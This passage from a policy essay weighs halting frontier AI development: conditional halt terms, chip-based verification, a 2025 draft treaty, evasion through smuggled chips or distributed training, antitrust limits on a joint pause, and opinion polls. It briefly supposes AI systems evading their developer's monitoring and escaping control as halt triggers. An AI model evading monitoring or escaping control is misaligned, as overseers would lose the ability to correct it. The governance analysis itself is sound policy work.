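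Automated research could change this. According to the summary of *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with the philosopher, the first laboratory whose AI systems rapidly improve themselves could gain a lead equivalent to many years. That lead would give it time to be careful, but the prospect of gaining it also gives every laboratory a stronger reason to race.

The best reply to the rival argument is that it applies to one company or country stopping alone. If all the leading developers stopped together, q would be small. Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because by then people would see the danger in existing systems rather than have to imagine it. This is plausible if the warnings come before the most dangerous step, but much less so if progress is sudden. Any such agreement would also depend on each side being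 able to detect cheating by the other.

### A halt with terms for resuming

A conditional halt combines parts of both positions. Development continues under safeguards until a stated condition is met, then stops until developers satisfy other conditions. Bostrom thinks allowing superintelligence only once it meets safety standards may be better in theory than banning it outright, but that the standards would be hard to write precisely enough.

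The terms of a halt would have to specify at least what triggers it, what work it covers, what evidence would end it and who judges that evidence. For example, a halt on AI systems that carry out research without human approval might begin when outside evaluators find that a system can evade its developer's monitoring, and cover that system and any stronger one. Safety research on weaker models would continue. Work could resume, at first with limited computing power, once independent teams had repeatedly tried and failed to make an improved version evade its monitoring.

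These terms answer several of the objections above. Tying the halt to evidence makes it less likely to come too early, and allowing safety research lets people learn during it. Resuming in stages avoids a sudden jump. The scientists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 had a similar plan, although they could test their precautions on a small scale.

The hardest term of a halt to write is the one covering what happens if the evidence remains inconclusive. If the halt continues by default, it could become permanent without anyone choosing that. Bostrom describes how this could happen even if everyone wanted superintelligence eventually, because at each deadline the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer. If the halt expires by default, like the 90-day orders in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer may resume dangerous work only because officials ran out of time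 or lacked proof.

A reasonable compromise would make whether a halt ends or continues by default depend on the possible harm. The halt could expire unless officials renewed it if people could contain and repair the damage. If the model might escape control permanently, the halt could continue until the developer met the terms, with regular public reviews of whether the research was making progress. If several reviews found no progress, legislators would have to choose openly between a lasting ban and accepting a known risk.

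### Which disagreements are about facts

Much of the dispute is about facts that nobody knows yet. People disagree about how likely a superintelligence is to escape control, how quickly safety research would reduce that risk during a halt, and whether rivals would stop too. They also disagree about whether advanced AI would greatly extend lives or mainly raise incomes. Better evidence could narrow all of these disagreements, though evidence about the risk of losing control might come too late.

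Other disagreements are about values. No experiment can show how much future generations should count, whether the sick have a stronger claim than the healthy, or whether a majority may accept a risk of death on behalf of everyone else. Where the burden of proof should fall depends partly on a value judgment about whether wrongly stopping or wrongly continuing would be worse, and partly on a prediction of how often each would happen.

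The disagreement about future generations matters most when the risk is low. Suppose that safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year and that advanced AI would end all ordinary deaths. Someone who counts only people alive today should want to wait while the risk is above roughly 7%, because above that level each year of waiting cuts it by more than the break-even amount. Someone who also counts future generations should usually keep waiting at much lower levels. Both would wait at a risk of 20%, but only the second would wait at 2%. If a halt did not reduce the risk and was certain to end, neither would have a reason to want it.

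## Whether a halt could be verified and enforced

Companies and governments that agree to stop training will want proof that the others have stopped too. Pacing the Frontier, a statement by AI company employees, called for tools that could confirm a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at once (Fortune, 2026).

Most plans for verifying a halt focus on chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides the task into locating the chips and checking that nobody is using them for a large training run.

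### Finding the chips

Monitoring would start at the factories. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting monitors at these points and tracking every new chip until it is installed in a registered data center. China is building its own supply chain, so monitors would need access there too.

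For chips already in use, owners would have to register their data centers, and officials would compare the register with manufacturers' sales records. Suppose the records show that a country bought the equivalent of a million H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit of comparison), but its registered sites hold only 980,000. The missing 20,000 may be broken, resold or hidden. Even this 2% discrepancy matters, because 20,000 H100s in one place could do 10^24 FLOP of training in about 14 hours.

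Inspectors would then search for the missing chips. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 need 70 megawatts and large power lines that satellites can see. Sixteen need about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. Scher and colleagues estimate that intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

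Cloud providers, which rent out chips, would have to check who their customers are and report suspicious use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that a customer could evade this by dividing a training run among several providers, much as criminals split bank deposits to stay below reporting limits. Providers would have to pool their records to detect this.

Whistleblowers could reveal sites that satellites miss, since even a secret data center needs engineers, technicians and suppliers. The draft agreement would ban retaliation against whistleblowers and offer them asylum, but there is no guarantee that any would come forward.

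### Checking what the chips are doing

The same chips can train a new model or run an old one. With the methods of 2025, training required chips to exchange data much faster than running a model did, so inspectors could fit slow cables that let a company serve its users but not train. They could also measure power use, monitor network traffic and rerun a sample of the company's declared jobs to see whether the results match. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) groups such methods into six layers, which cover the chips, the equipment around them and the staff.

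Controls built into the chips would need fewer inspectors. Al Ramiah and colleagues call their version of this system a "pause button" and compare several mechanisms:

| Mechanism | How it works | Research still needed in 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | A chip stops after a set amount of computation until its owner gets a new license | Up to a year | Skilled attackers could tamper with the software or forge a license |
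| Fixed sets | Limits on connections keep chips from forming large clusters | Less than a year | Developers can train over slower connections |
| Model locking | Chips encrypt a new model, so using it elsewhere requires a key | One to five years | The developer can still use the model internally |
| Tamper-proof caps | A sealed processor counts operations and stops the chip at a limit | Several years | Developers can split one run into many small ones |

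The quickest controls to introduce are therefore also the easiest to evade. Scher and colleagues expect secure chips to take two to five years to develop, and would rely on inspectors inside the data centers until then.

Al Ramiah and colleagues divide a pause into three phases, in which governments set rules, enforce them and then verify compliance. What governments learn from verification helps them revise the rules. The paper sets no thresholds of its own but cites, as examples from other proposals, 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. If both were adopted, a cluster well below the second threshold could still exceed the first. The second threshold corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, but a cluster of 10,000 running at half speed could pass 10^25 FLOP in 23 days.

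### The draft agreement of November 2025

A 2023 draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already proposed a worldwide moratorium modeled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The draft by Scher and colleagues is much more detailed. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and want a halt that could last for decades. Their limits are very strict:

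- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may give a model that already exists more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, which may use only listed techniques.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.

The ban would start at a tenth of the European Union's computation threshold for systemic risk. The largest Llama 3.1 model used 38 times the ban's limit.

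Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered and inspected site. Sixteen H100s would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Governments would locate the largest clusters first:

| Deadline | Clusters that governments must have located | Time for a cluster of this size to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
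| Day 1 | More than 10,000 H100s | 1.2 days |
| Day 10 | More than 1,000 | 12 days |
| Day 100 | More than 100 | 117 days |
| Year 2 | More than 16 | 2 years |

If governments met these deadlines, they would find each cluster at about the time it could finish a forbidden run, or slightly before. But the main text of the agreement gives them only 120 days to find every cluster, which looks unrealistic because Scher and colleagues themselves doubt that small clusters are easy to find. If inspectors could not tell what a site's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

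The agreement could come about in six stages. In the first, the United States and China would make joint declarations and share information. In the second, they would exchange confidential reports and give notice of large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them, and in the fourth the agreement would take effect. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence with those solutions in place.

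The inspection rules have a serious flaw because the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites. Inspecting a suspicious site requires the consent of the agreement's Executive Council, and those two countries are its first members. If one refused, the other would have to rely on spies and satellites. Penalties would begin with diplomatic pressure and sanctions and could escalate to narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort. A small country might believe that threat, but it would be much less credible against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons.

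### Ways around the limits

#### Smuggled chips

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Gathered in one place, 100,000 H100s could do about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP of training in a month, more than twice the threshold in California's law. But a site that large would be hard to hide, so smuggled chips are more dangerous in clusters of a few hundred or a thousand.

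#### More efficient training

Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. Training a 10^24 FLOP model on 16 H100s takes two years today, but after two years of such progress, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 81 days. At the fastest rate Barnett collected, sixtyfold a year, they could do it in 12 days after only one year. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that as the site needed for training shrinks, governments could still control registered chips and new purchases, but locating hidden chips would become intractable.

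The draft agreement would therefore also ban research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. This ban would be much harder to verify than a limit on training. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to interview and track. But a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) accepts that inspectors could not rule out progress in small secret data centers, though they could keep the results from being used in the large ones they monitor.

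#### Training spread over many sites

A developer could divide a training run among many clusters that are each too small to register. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) studies a rich developer who tries to train a model like the largest Llama 3.1 this way over ordinary home internet connections. By the draft agreement's figures, about 76 clusters of 16 H100s could do the necessary computation in a year and would cost roughly $38 million. Slow connections would raise the cost, but it would still be small for a large company or a government.

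Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The largest Llama 3.1 model is 40 times that size, so training a frontier model this way would still be a big step. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, lowering the size at which owners must register, or asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic. Each measure would affect more people who have nothing to do with frontier AI, and a skilled developer might disguise the traffic.

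#### Models that people already have

A halt would leave existing models in use, including those that anyone can download, the best of which are some months behind the best closed models. The draft agreement limits further training of these models to prevent large improvements, but 16 unregistered H100s could reach that limit in 73 days.

Companies could also use their existing models to do research. Scher and colleagues concentrated on preventing new training because they did not think the models available at the time could contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption is out of date. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors.

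Slow cables would not prevent this, because they are designed to let finished models run. Inspectors would have to see what people were asking the models to do, which would expose private data and trade secrets. Scher and colleagues foresaw that controls would have to become more invasive once models could automate much of AI research.

### Who has to stop

How much time a halt gains depends mostly on who joins it:

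| Who stops | What it would stop | Who could continue | Time until someone else catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Its own training | All its rivals | A few months at most |
| The United States | American frontier training | Chinese companies | About six months |
| The United States and China | Nearly all frontier training today | Companies elsewhere and secret projects | Perhaps two years |
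| Nearly all countries, by treaty | Open large-scale training everywhere | Hidden sites and countries that withdraw | As long as the treaty holds |

Scher and colleagues estimated the figures for countries in 2025, and the American lead may have changed since. A rival could also take much longer to build superintelligence than to catch up with today's models.

The two governments together could do far more than either alone, because they could pressure other countries and the companies that supply chips. A halt by one company achieves the least but is the easiest to check, since outside evaluators already work inside Anthropic and could confirm that it had stopped.

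### Whether companies may agree to stop

If all the leading companies stopped together, none would fall behind the others. But American antitrust law may forbid such an agreement. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they treat some agreements, including most that limit output, as illegal whatever the reason. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause could fall into this category. Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might not count safety among them, since the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

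The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. If each decides for itself, the risk is small. It would be riskier for each to sign a contract with the same auditor, who would tell them all to pause when one company's model failed a test. A formal agreement between the companies is the riskiest. Felstead points out that firm commitments, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to work but also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists.

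In an essay on September 12, 2026, Amodei called for companies to slow the pace of progress, though not to halt training, and wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety discussions. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies did not have to wait for an exemption to begin. Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down and that this made their subscriptions less valuable.

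The subscribers want triple damages and a court order. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not internal documents. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for an exemption.

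Executives who praise the same idea in public have not necessarily made an agreement, so the plaintiffs may well lose. But the threat of years in court could discourage companies from even discussing a pause.

An antitrust waiver looks unlikely. Senator Hawley, who supports strict AI rules, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for a waiver a ruse and propose another way to organize safety talks. Felstead would prefer a law requiring developers to stop at stated thresholds, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. The emergency orders in the July text of the FRONTIER Act would avoid the antitrust problem for the same reason. Until Congress acts, antitrust officials could publish guidance on what safety cooperation they would accept.

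### What nobody has tried

Arms control offers some encouragement, because it suggests that countries will let foreign inspectors into sensitive places. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of the 97 chemical weapons factories that governments declared. But North Korea left the main nuclear treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. Unlike hidden uranium, a hidden stock of chips can also become more useful every year as software improves.

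No treaty has put inspectors inside a rival's AI data centers, and nobody has tested the full set of checks against a government determined to cheat. Countries could begin testing well before they agreed to a halt. For example, one country could run a mix of permitted and forbidden jobs in its own data center and see how often another country's inspectors could tell them apart.

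## What experts and the public say in surveys

A halt that inspectors could verify would still need political support, and officials would want to know how far specialists agree about when to use it. Surveys can help gauge both. They are poor evidence about whether a halt would reduce the risk, because most respondents know little about how AI models fail, and the specialists disagree with each other.

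### AI researchers

In the spring of 2023, Schuett and colleagues sent 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society a list of 50 practices that developers of very advanced AI might adopt. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023) reports that 98% of the 51 who replied agreed that a developer should assess a model's risks before deploying it. On average, respondents agreed with every practice on the list, including pausing development if a model showed sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though they did not have to specify which capabilities would qualify.

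*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 people, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked at other companies or nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

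Interview participants were divided over whether to set red lines. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that, if crossed, should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments. That response could be much milder than a halt, so participants who supported red lines did not necessarily want to stop AI development.

Researchers' views differed most by employer on whether there is a clear path to AI that can do AI research. Those at frontier companies mostly saw one, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Views on red lines were less tied to employer. The people quoted against fixed red lines include one at a frontier company, one who had left such a company and one at a nonprofit.

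Even supporters of red lines saw three difficulties. First, a limit precise enough to test may no longer match the danger it is meant to prevent. Second, some participants thought enforcement would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Third, a former employee of a frontier company warned that a limit set too early could block useful work, while one set too late would be useless when needed. Another former employee called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because they are crude but everyone can see how they work.

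Almost all the participants favored more transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed limits. Their suggestions included requiring companies to report how much of their AI research they have automated, and giving outsiders more information about internal deployment. These suggestions are closer to the federal bill that would monitor self-improving AI than to the moratorium proposed in California.

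The interviews are better evidence about the researchers' reasons than about how common each view is. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of the 25 came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. The AI model Claude helped sort the answers into categories, and some totals depend on how strictly one reads the answers. According to the study's summary, 17 of the 25 expected companies to keep more of these advanced models for internal use, but in the detailed results the figure is half of the 20 participants who addressed the question clearly.

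Some of the skeptics may also have changed their minds. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development work, according to *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The interviews contain only secondhand evidence about China. A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that people on the social network Weibo think an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, is impossible or years away. The professor also said that Chinese companies mostly want to make money from applications. If Chinese officials also doubt that an intelligence explosion is near, they have less reason to join a halt meant to prevent one.

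### Is AI moving too fast?

The Associated Press and the research organization NORC polled 2,140 US adults on September 24–28, 2026, and 64% said that AI in the United States was developing too fast. About a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

Other pollsters got similar answers earlier in the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports a February survey in which 63% held that view and 16% chose "not sure", an option Pew offered. A May YouGov poll for *The Economist* put the share at 71%. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports on a slightly different question, with about 60% of registered voters saying the use of AI was moving too quickly.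 The lowest figure was in a September poll, where half of voters said AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

Republicans and Democrats may be growing further apart in their views on the pace of AI. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll four months later, the figures were 76% and 54%. In mid-September, President Trump had attacked calls for a slowdown, which may have influenced Republicans, but the two pollsters also used different samples and wording. It would take several rounds of the same poll to tell whether the gap is widening.

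People can also think AI is moving too fast for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting American workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A halt to frontier training would do little for someone worried about losing a job to an existing model.

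### From slowing down to approval and bans

Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, polled voters on the 2028 presidential election and found that they want the next president to back an AI slowdown (Hashim et al., December 2026). A slowdown could mean anything from a few weeks' delay to years without a new model, so legislators can learn more from polls about particular rules.

In a February 2025 poll, 73% of Americans supported requiring advanced AI models to meet safety and security standards and get approval from a government board before deployment, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. Only 7% preferred no regulation of developers, and 20% were unsure. These answers add up to 100%, so nobody was recorded as choosing a middle course such as disclosure or liability, which some of the 73% might have preferred.

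The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that supports stronger AI rules, conducted that poll for Transformer. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on the subject again on June 10–11, 2026. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a statement that mentioned no drawbacks, which tends to produce high numbers. The survey ended the day before the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, so it does not measure how people felt about a real shutdown.

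To test the effect of wording, the AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight different ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models, the version closest to what the Trump administration has set up. A majority supported oversight every time, but the choice of question changed the result by up to 19 points, far more than the survey's margin of error of 4.2 points.

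The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for both a pause and a ban, surveyed 2,000 US adults in September and October 2025 for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). About three-quarters wanted strong regulation, with oversight like that of medicines instead of self-regulation by the industry. A majority also opposed developing human-level AI until someone proves it safe and controllable, a condition that for now would work much like a ban.

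An outright ban appears to have less public support than an approval requirement, though it can still win a majority. The clearest comparison is a January 2025 YouGov poll in Britain for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. In that poll, 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% supported outlawing AI smarter than humans.

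*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, though people can oppose this without wanting to make it illegal. The February 2025 poll for Transformer also found that the public would rather ban AI development than have no regulation at all, but respondents had to choose between two extremes that few legislators propose.

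### When caution has a price

Some polls ask people to weigh caution against something they could lose by being cautious. News organizations paid for two of these. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports one, conducted with the Harris polling company, and Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) describes the other, a Fox News poll. Gallup conducted a third for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on keeping the United States ahead in technology. Public Citizen, one of the groups suing to stop frontier development, cites the Gallup poll in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026). The table also includes a May 2026 result from *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) and a figure that Hashim, Irwin and Ford cited in September.

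| Date | Who answered | What caution was weighed against | Chose caution | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | US adults | Later breakthroughs | 77% | Axios |
| September 2025 | US adults | Slower development of AI | 80% | Public Citizen |
| December 2025 | Registered voters | Rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | Balara |
| May 2026 | Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement | Beating China, even with fewer safeguards | 42% | *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* |
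| September 2026 | US voters | China getting ahead | 60% | Hashim and colleagues |

Merely mentioning China does not seem to reduce support for caution much. In the Fox News poll, people chose between a careful approach and a fast one, and could easily have believed that a careful country would stay ahead anyway. The September 2026 question explicitly included falling behind, and 60% still agreed that the United States should slow down to make AI safe "even if that means China gets ahead of us". Support was about 20 points lower than in the Fox News poll, plausibly because the later question stated the loss plainly, although the polls were nine months apart and surveyed different people.

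Trump's most committed supporters were evenly split, with 42% for safety and 42% for speed. But in the Gallup survey, 79% of Republicans wanted the government to keep its rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, compared with 88% of Democrats. An October 2026 poll found more than 70% support for safety measures in Iowa and Ohio, where voters preferred them to winning the AI race (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*).

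Safety groups choose the questions in their polls and tend to publish the polls that support their views. The Fox News and Gallup results suggest that the public's caution is real. But a question about slower progress in general is a weak test of that caution, because people might answer differently if told that a one-year halt would delay a particular cancer treatment by a year, or that a company near them would lay off its staff.

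### How much political weight these opinions carry

A large majority can have little influence if few people base their vote on the issue. According to the pollster David Shor, cited by Hashim and colleagues, AI ranked 22nd among the issues that mattered most to American voters in September 2026, roughly level with crime. A senator who opposed licensing would therefore probably have lost few votes over it that autumn.

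Americans' demand for AI regulation is at least steady. In February and March 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The share was 68% in June and July, but with about 1,300 people in each survey, the difference could be chance. Among Republicans, the share rose from 53% to 58%, according to the center's *AI W38 Topline*. In the summer survey, 63% of heavy AI users gave this answer, so the demand does not come only from people who avoid the technology.

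Many of the same people doubt that the government would do the job well. In the early 2026 poll by Fox News, 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 39% of adults said they trusted neither to do a good job, more than chose either party (Labow). A licensing agency that made an early mistake could quickly lose public support.

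Voters are much more evenly divided on international cooperation than on safety rules. In a poll on May 15–18, 2026, Fox News found that 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. About six in ten Democrats favored coordination, while six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone. This division is a serious obstacle for supporters of a long halt, which would need China's cooperation.
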